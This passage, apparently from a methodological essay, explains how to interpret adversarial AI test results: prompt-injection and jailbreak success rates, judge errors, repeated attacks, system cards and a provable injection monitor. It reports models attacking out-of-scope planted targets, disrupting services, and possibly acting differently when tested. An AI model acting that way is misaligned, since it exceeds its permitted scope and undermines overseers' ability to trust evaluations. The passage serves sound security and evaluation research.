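In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, the arm without a history had 36 runs of 15 attempts each, and none succeeded. If n independent trials all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, which gives the highest success rate at which all n trials would fail at least 5% of the time.

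| Unit | Trials | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 540 | 0.55% of attempts |
| Run | 36 | 8.0% of runs |

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, these limits agree, because 15 attempts at 0.55% give a run an 8% chance of success. They differ when attempts in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the attacker finds a good approach in 8% of runs, and every attempt would work in those runs and none in the others. The success rate per attempt is then also 8%, about 15 times the 0.55% limit. Yet 36 runs would produce no success about 5% of the time. The limit for runs is correct in both cases, but the limit for attempts holds only if attempts are independent.

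Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher limit of 9.6% because they use a two-sided interval. Even the 36 runs are weak evidence of how the attacker would do in a new scenario, because they cover only three scenarios.

Statisticians can adjust for this kind of dependence. If n attempts come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, the *effective sample size* is roughly

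n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 540 attempts in groups of 15, a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 225, and a ρ of 1 gives 36. If no attempt succeeds, the tester can't estimate ρ from the data and has to take it from another experiment or assume the worst case, a ρ of 1.

Strong claims require many runs. To show that an attacker succeeds in less than 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs without a success, and to show less than 1%, 299. The runs in the benchmark took 6.6 minutes on average, so 299 runs would take about 33 hours if done one after another.

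Replays of the same attack should also be grouped in the analysis. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, 62 recorded sequences produced 558 trials, nine for each sequence. A strong sequence may succeed in most of its trials, so the nine results are not independent. To account for this, they drew 62 sequences at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and each time recalculated the rates from all the trials of the drawn sequences. This *bootstrap* gave a range of 7.3% to 17.2% for attacks replayed on a different model. Treating every trial as independent would have given about 8.5% to 15.1%, which is too narrow.

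### Runs that reach the limit

A curve of success rate against number of attempts is more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the budget that interests them. However, an attacker that expects a short run may use a different strategy, so the start of a long run's curve may not match the results of a short run.

Most runs in the benchmark reached the limit of 15 attempts without a success. For these, the tester knows only that 15 attempts weren't enough. Researchers call such results *censored*, like the survival times of patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

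Censoring is harder to handle when runs end early for other reasons. Thirteen of the 945 runs stopped because the check used during the test had recorded an event that the final criterion didn't count as a success. A standard method is to calculate, for each attempt t, the number of successes dₜ divided by the number of runs still going nₜ. The share of runs that succeed by attempt k is then

1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₖ/nₖ).

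This formula assumes that the runs that ended early would have gone on like the others. That is doubtful here, because an attacker that triggered the check may have been close to a real success. Jain and colleagues instead give an overall rate of 11.4% if none of the 13 would have succeeded and 12.8% if all of them would have.

The attempt limit can change which target looks safer. Attackers had beaten Opus 4.6 slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after 10 attempts, but less often after 15. Neither difference is large enough to rank the two models.

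The curve was still rising at 15 attempts. Over the last five attempts, about 0.5% of the remaining runs succeeded at each attempt. If that continued for another 15 attempts, the overall rate would reach about 18%. If the attack had already succeeded in every vulnerable case, the rate would stay at 11.4%. The data are consistent with both outcomes, so a tester who wants to know the rate after 30 attempts has to run 30 attempts.

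### Stopping when the result looks good

Ending a run at its first success is harmless if the rule is settled in advance, but ending the whole test when the result looks good can make a system seem safer than it is. If an attacker beats a system in 10% of runs, a test of 20 runs has a 12% chance of finding no successes. A developer who repeats the test up to five times and reports only a test with no successes has a 48% chance of getting one to report.

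Tava discloses a milder case. The plan was to call an attacker less varied if the variety of its attacks was clearly below 75% of the starting level and it met some conditions on effectiveness. All six checks at rounds 4 and 8 failed. Training stopped after round 12, partly for budget reasons, but the decision came after measurements in all three runs had fallen clearly below the threshold. The final checks used newly generated attacks, which helps, but they covered the same 26 requests. Tava therefore calls its intervals nominal, meaning that the stated 95% confidence doesn't account for how the experiment ended.

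*Anytime-valid* methods let testers look at the results as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so a large win is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a tester wants to rule out a success rate of 10% or more per run. The tester starts with 1 point and multiplies the total by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, after each failed run and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, after each successful run. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.98/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the total stays the same on average. If the true rate is higher, the total falls on average. In both cases, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks.

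After 36 failed runs in a row, the tester has about 21 points and can rule out a rate of 10%. A single success would take about 19 more failed runs to make up for. If the tester had planned 36 runs in advance, the same result would have ruled out any rate above 8%, so being free to stop at any time weakens the result only a little. The tester must choose the multipliers before starting, and each run must be a fresh trial.

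### Test cases that wear out

Developers can also spoil a test by using the same cases to choose between versions of a defence. Suppose 20 versions all let through 30% of attacks, and a developer tests each on 100 cases. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will appear to let through about 21% by luck. On new cases, it would let through about 30%. The developer learns a little about the particular cases from each score, much as someone querying a linear sketch learns a little about its hidden matrix from each answer.

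Using the test data to choose a baseline can also distort the comparison. Bhatti and Vaddina studied *safety routers*, programs that send each request to one of several models. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and some choose that model using the test answers. With 44 models to choose from and whole categories of request held out for testing, the model chosen this way gave no harmful replies on the test data. The model chosen using other data, as anyone deploying a system would have to do, gave harmful replies 11.3% of the time. The gap depended heavily on the judge, and shrank to about one percentage point when one of the two judges scored alone. The same problem arises when a tester compares an adaptive attack with whichever fixed list did best on the test cases, so the tester should choose that list using separate cases.

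The simplest way to correct for selecting extreme results is to do new runs. After their first results, Jain and colleagues reran three scenarios in which one model had looked weakest, with four times as many runs per model. The success rates against those models fell from 60% to 50%, from 53% to 43% and from 13% to 7%. Chance could explain each drop, but some decline is likely whenever a tester retests the most extreme results. The largest differences between models remained.

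### A gain that disappeared when the runs matched

A comparison can go wrong even if a tester selects the attacks fairly. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs in which five models faced malicious instructions in the files that give an agent new skills. For each model, the attacker chose a template based on half of the reruns, and Bhatti and Vaddina scored it on the other half. The attacker's success rate was 80.6%, compared with 70.3% for a standard template, an apparent gain of 10.35 percentage points.

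But besides the template, the two sets of runs differed in run configurations and in sandbox mode, which controls how far the agent is isolated from the rest of the computer. A template run more often under easy conditions will look stronger, even if it works no better than others under the same conditions.

| Runs compared | Standard template | Chosen template | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 70.3% | 80.6% | 10.35 points |
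| Same rerun numbers | 74.7% | 78.5% | 3.75 points |
| Same rerun numbers and sandbox mode | 78.2% | 79.5% | 1.31 points |

The last gain had a range of −3.6 to 8.2 points, so it could easily be zero. Bhatti and Vaddina don't treat 1.31 as the true gain either, because a rerun number is an arbitrary label. When they also matched the runs by their actual configuration, the change in success depended on whether they weighted configurations or runs equally, since a few small groups had extreme results.

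After matching, GPT-5.4 still flagged the injection about 20 points less often with the chosen template, under both weightings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that choosing a template can make one model less likely to flag an attack, but not the claim that it makes attacks on these models more successful.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will average

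(share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each target and attack method.

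Extra attempts make wrong verdicts more damaging. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, an attacker that never really succeeds will appear to succeed in 14% of runs with 15 attempts, and in 63% of runs with 100. An attacker that sees the verdicts can push these false success rates higher, because it will keep rewriting whatever the judge scores highly, and so search for the judge's mistakes as well as the target's.

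MT-JailBench shows how much the judge can affect the measured success rates of multi-turn attacks. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% on GPT-5. On GPT-4o, it fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, which moved the method from third place among five to last. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, and it moved from fourth place to second.

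The lower figures aren't necessarily the true ones. If each of three judges catches 90% of real successes and their errors are independent, requiring all three to agree will count only 73% of them. An attack guided by a lenient judge may also stop too early, at a reply that only that judge counts as a success. With a stricter judge from the start, the attack might have continued and succeeded, but rescoring old runs can't show whether it would have.

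Programs that check for exact text can be wrong too. The main criterion of Jain and colleagues usually checked only particular parts of the target's output. A broader one searched all of it for forbidden text and found 152 successes instead of 108. The count rose from 25 to 48 for Opus 4.6 but only from 30 to 34 for GPT-5.4, so Opus 4.6 went from the lower count to the higher one. Some of the extra cases were real leaks that a filter for refusals had excluded. In others, the target only repeated text the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule against printing it but reveals nothing new.

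Testers can reduce these problems by guiding the attack with one judge and counting successes with another. People should also check a sample of both successes and failures.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A test can produce many successful attacks that use only a few different ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks, then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks.

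| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of three new attacks after training | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The larger collection led to the weaker defence. Chance could explain this gap, since there were only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

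According to the researchers, a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Tava's results fit this explanation, since the attacks became less varied while their success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

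Removing exact copies does little, because attacks with different wording, and even different targets, can rely on the same idea. When Jain and colleagues removed exact copies from the 108 successful messages in their benchmark, all 108 remained. Lambda, the company where they work, grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a competition. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the trick that gets an expenses assistant to accept a fake approval from a vice-president also makes a supply agent order 50 times too much stock.

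Testers can get a better count by sorting successful attacks by technique and reporting the number of techniques alongside the number of successes. In the experiment Zorz describes, the researchers built a system that does this during training and gives the attacker an extra reward for trying a technique it hasn't used before. *AutoPI* (2026), which also sorts injections by technique, points out that earlier work had no fixed list of techniques for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences. Until testers share such a list, one study may count ten techniques where another would count three.

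## What can each kind of test support?

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that this adversary, with this knowledge and budget, did not find one. Nasr and colleagues therefore consider a defence not robust if any adaptive attack method beats it, and all twelve defences they tested failed by that standard.

The people who rely on a system care about v, the highest chance of success among all the attackers they might face. A test estimates S(π), the chance for one attacker π, and

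S(π) ≤ v.

A high result shows that v is high. A low result leaves v anywhere between the measured rate and 100%.

The exception is a search that covers every possibility. In the guessing game where any gap stays in one place, a tester who sends all 1,023 versions of the email and sees the filter block each one has shown that there is no gap. Nobody can do this with a language model, which accepts far more inputs than anyone could send.

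An attack scored as a success must also have actually worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited the scoring system. Developers and attackers can also disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek, after a researcher reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, public information.

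### The strongest claim for each adversary

Suppose testers attack the email assistant with all three kinds of adversary. The table uses invented figures. For each result, it gives the strongest claim the result could support and a similar claim that goes too far.

| Adversary | Strongest claim | Claim that goes too far | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The assistant obeyed 2% of the 500 injected emails on this list. | The assistant resists 98% of injected emails. | Real attackers send the same mix of emails and don't change them after a failure. |
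| Reactive | Attackers of this kind, who saw every reply and had 15 attempts, succeeded in 8% of runs on tasks like these. | Anyone with 15 attempts has at most an 8% chance. | No other attacker would make better use of 15 attempts. |
| Learning | An attacker trained against this version can succeed in at least 30% of runs. | The worst case is 30%, because further training didn't help. | Training stopped helping because no better attack exists, and not because this attacker got stuck. |

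A claim about "attackers of this kind" needs its own evidence. A test with one attacking model supports a claim about that model. To make a claim about experienced security testers, the developer has to recruit several of them, and even then the average can mislead. If one tester out of 20 succeeds in every run and the others always fail, the average success rate is 5%, but a user targeted by the successful tester faces a rate of 100%.

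The result for a learning adversary is a lower limit, within the usual margin of error from the number of runs, because the trained attacker exists and can attack again. The limit is most useful when it is high, since a developer who finds 30% unacceptable doesn't need to know the true maximum. A low limit is much less informative because another attacker may do better. In the *CoER* experiments, outside attackers did better than the one trained against the finished defender.

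### Reading two system cards

Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both fixed and reactive jailbreak tests. OpenAI ran them on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests in its products.

For the fixed test, OpenAI collected prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did. This supports the claim that Astra resists most of the attacks in the collection, but it doesn't show how much more robust Astra is than its predecessors. OpenAI notes that the predecessors' lower scores are expected because the attackers had targeted those models. A fair comparison would need attacks developed with equal effort against each model. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce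 training data, so Astra's high score is unlikely to come only from familiarity with one attacker's style.

In a separate account of the model's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers developed those tests against Sol or older models too, the comparison has the same problem.

In the reactive test, attackers talk to the model and adapt their strategy to its answers. OpenAI gives them n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it never provides unsafe help. It calls this a "worst-case" success rate, which is accurate for the worst of n attempts by these attackers, but readers could easily take it to mean the worst that any attacker could do. The attackers differed considerably from those used in Astra's training, which makes the result stronger evidence.

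For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI reports that robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These rates are per query to the defending model, so they don't measure the share of attackers who fail, since one attacker can make many queries. If queries were independent, an attacker who made 100 at the 99.79% rate would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. On average, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from an existing collection, so this is a result for a fixed adversary with repeated tries rather than an adaptive one.

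If attempts on the same scenario are independent, the 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test means the average attempt succeeded at least 0.59% of the time. That is nearly three times the 0.21% failure rate per query in OpenAI's own test, which produced the 99.79% figure, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed. But OpenAI had trained Astra against the same general kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, which may explain why attacks from elsewhere succeeded more often.

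Results of zero are particularly easy to misread. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed easier targets, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked them. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every limit, because the test covered only two planted services in unusual circumstances.

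In a different test, on simulated office tasks, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases with its basic setup, but in 0.3% when OpenAI also gave it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy was meant to make the model more careful. It may have had an unexpected side effect, but more likely disruptions were rare in both setups and, by chance, appeared in only one set of results.

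Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is the result of a search, so its strength depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. It doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, so it is consistent with the tree search described earlier, which sometimes succeeded against Fable 5.1.

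Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in some areas, is its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. This result ranks Claude models on one set of attacks. In Anthropic's products, a classifier can block a request and send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the prompt injection tests use the same setup. Some of the measured resistance may therefore come from the classifier or Opus 4.8, and a developer who used the new model without them might get a different result.

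An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The claim that Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts would be true but badly misleading if it didn't mention the coding environment.

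### When attackers can choose

A developer who uses a success rate to estimate the risk in actual use has to make assumptions about who will attack, which route they will choose and how they will respond to defences.

Suppose the email assistant also reads calendar entries. An injected email succeeds 1% of the time and an injected calendar entry 50% of the time. If 90% of attackers use email and 10% use the calendar, the overall success rate is

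0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

The developer then improves the email filter so that only 0.1% of injected emails succeed, and the calculated rate falls to about 5.1%. But attackers who learn that the calendar works better will all use it, and they will succeed 50% of the time both before and after the improvement.

Let sᵢ be the success rate of route i and qᵢ the share of attackers who use it. If the shares are fixed, the overall success rate is Σ qᵢsᵢ. If every attacker can find and use the best route, the overall rate is the largest sᵢ.

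The US Department of Homeland Security used fixed probabilities in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages, including the attacker's choice of target and agent and the authorities' chances of stopping the attack. Experts estimated a probability for every outcome at each stage, so the model represented the attackers' decisions as chance events.

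A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach in its 2008 report, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. The department had adapted a method from nuclear reactor safety. The probabilities in that method can describe equipment failures or natural disasters, but terrorists can watch what the government does and change their plans. The committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be a result of the analysis, not an input.

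For example, if scientists discovered that one of the agents was far more effective than they had thought, the estimated damage from that agent would change without affecting the model's probability that terrorists would choose it. Experts could have accounted for attackers' reasoning in their estimates, but only by working through the attacker's entire decision, and the committee saw no evidence that they had done this.

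The department also estimated how many attacks a group would complete before the authorities stopped it. If a first attack succeeds and each further one succeeds with probability λ, the expected total is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The department's original formula gave 1.25, and a later version gave 91. The committee considered even the correct formula unrealistic because it assumes that λ stays the same. Given how the United States had responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, the committee expected every probability in the model to change after a first attack.

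The National Academies recommended models in which attackers observe the defences and try to achieve their own goals. In one such model, the government invests in defences, the attackers see this and choose a plan, and the government responds with what it has. The committee also discussed studying how each side would respond through red-team exercises, in which people play the attackers and try to win (National Academies). The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

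These models assume that attackers choose well, so nobody has to predict exactly what terrorists will do. This assumption gives a cautious estimate of the risk, which can be too high because real attackers may not know about the weakest route or may lack the skill to use it. For the email assistant, the actual success rate would probably be between 5.1% and 50%. An adaptive test can improve the estimates of sᵢ, but it can't show how many people will attack or what they want.

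### From attacker effort to expected harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to cause harm from cases based on the measures that control a dangerous model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops a case of the second kind for a hypothetical assistant.

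The adversary here is a beginner with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with the assistant's help. The developer first measures how much the safeguards slow such a person down. Experts write a representative list of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after a given amount of time.

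The developer lets testers continue after the system catches them, since banning them would interrupt the search, and adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account. A separate team of testers measures that time. Combining the testers' results gives E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a beginner would make each day if there were no safeguards. It would then take r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards, and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that people would make the same requests in the same order in both cases, so their chance of success is the same at the end:

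p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

The expected annual harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm that would be expected without the assistant to find out how much the assistant adds.

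A simplified example shows how the testers' time affects the result. Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and half give up after 40 days and the other half after 80. Without safeguards, each person has a 10% chance of success after 30 days and none before then, so about 10 succeed. If the safeguards add 30 days, only the 50 people who are still trying on day 60 have a chance, and about 5 succeed. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra time to 5 days, everyone is still trying on day 35, and about 10 succeed again.

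Reports of how long experts took to break a safeguard can be easy to misread. If an expert found a jailbreak in 40 hours, that is an upper limit on the effort required. Another expert might need less time, and a beginner who finds the method online might need only minutes. If the expert found nothing in 40 hours, that is a lower limit, but only for that expert and the methods they tried.

Clymer and colleagues have testers continue after the assistant's release to deal with published jailbreaks. The testers can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real users might. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In an example simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, because each attempt to cause harm was slow. A month would be too long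 if someone could cause the harm in a few days or with a handful of requests, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the paid testers are more skilled on average than the beginners, that attempts don't affect one another, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all the assumptions cautious.

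The National Research Council's criticism applies to part of this model. The analysis calculates how many people persist, with longer delays making more of them give up. But the number who start is an input, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change it. A well-known jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise. If it doubled the number who start in the simplified example, about 20 people would succeed instead of 10. A developer could allow for this by making the number who start depend on how easy the assistant is to misuse, although there may be little data on how strong the effect is.

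The safety case also depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in use, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

### What a proof adds

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers typically define formal security by considering every attacker within certain limits, such as a limit on computing power. Unlike failed attacks, a proof can therefore support the claim that no attacker within those limits can succeed. The claim covers only the property proved and depends on the proof's assumptions.

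*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) combines a proof with measurements in one system. A language model answers requests using inputs from four channels, in order of trust: the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents and web pages. A separate program, the monitor, decides which task the model performs and whether any outside action, such as sending an email, can go ahead. It bases these decisions on the channel each input came through and ignores the wording.

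When the system combines inputs, the result gets the lowest trust level among them. The task comes from the most trusted channel, and an action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. Whoever writes a web page can't raise its trust level by stating that it comes from the operator.

The proof establishes *non-interference*, which means that untrusted inputs can't affect certain outputs. Let h be the trusted inputs, u and u′ any two versions of the untrusted inputs, and g the monitor's decision about the task and any actions. Non-interference requires

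g(h, u) = g(h, u′)

for every choice of h, u and u′. As far as the monitor's decision is concerned, a web page with an instruction to email a file to a stranger is no different from a blank page.

Shkolnikov proved this by checking all 8,729 input configurations up to a certain size and finding no violations. An exhaustive check is possible because the monitor uses only a small set of trust labels, whereas a language model can receive almost any text. Because combining inputs never raises their trust level, Shkolnikov could extend the result to inputs that have gone through any number of steps.

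The proof covers the monitor's decisions but not the text of the model's answer. To protect the text, the system has the model rewrite each less trusted input as plain facts, without any commands. It then labels each input with its trust level before the model writes an answer. Shkolnikov could only measure how well this works.

| What an attacker tries to do | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the task or trigger an action | Any untrusted input | Impossible under the proof's assumptions |
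| Trigger an action | Adaptive | 0 of 12 attempts succeeded |
| Make the answer follow an injected instruction | Fixed | 94% stopped, compared with 27% without the defence |
| Make the answer follow an injected instruction | Adaptive, up to ten tries | 87% stopped |
| Put a false fact in the answer | Fixed | 82% stopped, compared with 67% without the defence |

The second row would be weak evidence by itself, because twelve failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. The proof rules out any success if its assumptions hold.

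The fall from 94% to 87% could be due to chance, because the adaptive result covers only 30 scenarios and its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%. The attackers that produced the 87% result included one that saw only the system's answers and one that knew the defence in detail. A third kind, which coordinated injections across several channels, failed in all 30 scenarios. Every attacker used the same language model to write its attacks, so the results show little about what a more capable model or a skilled person could do.

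Shkolnikov draws one conclusion that goes further than the test allows. The attacker that saw only answers also received a judge's verdict on each attempt, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so Shkolnikov argues that a real attacker who sees only answers could do no better. That follows only if the real attacker has no better model and no more than ten tries. Elsewhere, Shkolnikov accepts that surviving attacks by a defence's own designer is only a minimum standard, and invites others to attack the system.

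Most of the remaining failures changed the format or language of an answer. In one case, the model wrote a haiku about two characters instead of summarising their relationship. False statements could do more damage. An injected web page can't make the system transfer money, but a false statement in a summary might persuade the reader to transfer it.

The guarantee also depends on the parts of the system that Shkolnikov assumes nobody has compromised: the operator, the process that assigns inputs to channels, the monitor, and the program that carries out actions. If someone mistakenly connects a public web feed to the operator's channel, the monitor will treat text from strangers as trusted instructions. The language model doesn't have to be trustworthy. Even if its supplier had secretly trained it to ignore the defence, it could write a bad answer but couldn't authorise an action.

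CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also comes with a proof. According to Shkolnikov, that proof covers a policy on what an agent's tools can do and how data can flow between them. CaMeL's guarantee therefore applies to the agent's tool calls, while Shkolnikov's applies to every channel the model reads. Neither guarantee covers an injection that changes only the wording of an answer.

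Testers can use a proof to decide what to test. For Shkolnikov's system, useful tests would include trying to get untrusted text into the operator's channel, looking for errors in the monitor's code, and measuring how often an adaptive attacker can plant a false statement that a reader would believe. Repeatedly using a web page to request a forbidden action would reveal little unless the monitor's code differs from the design in the proof.
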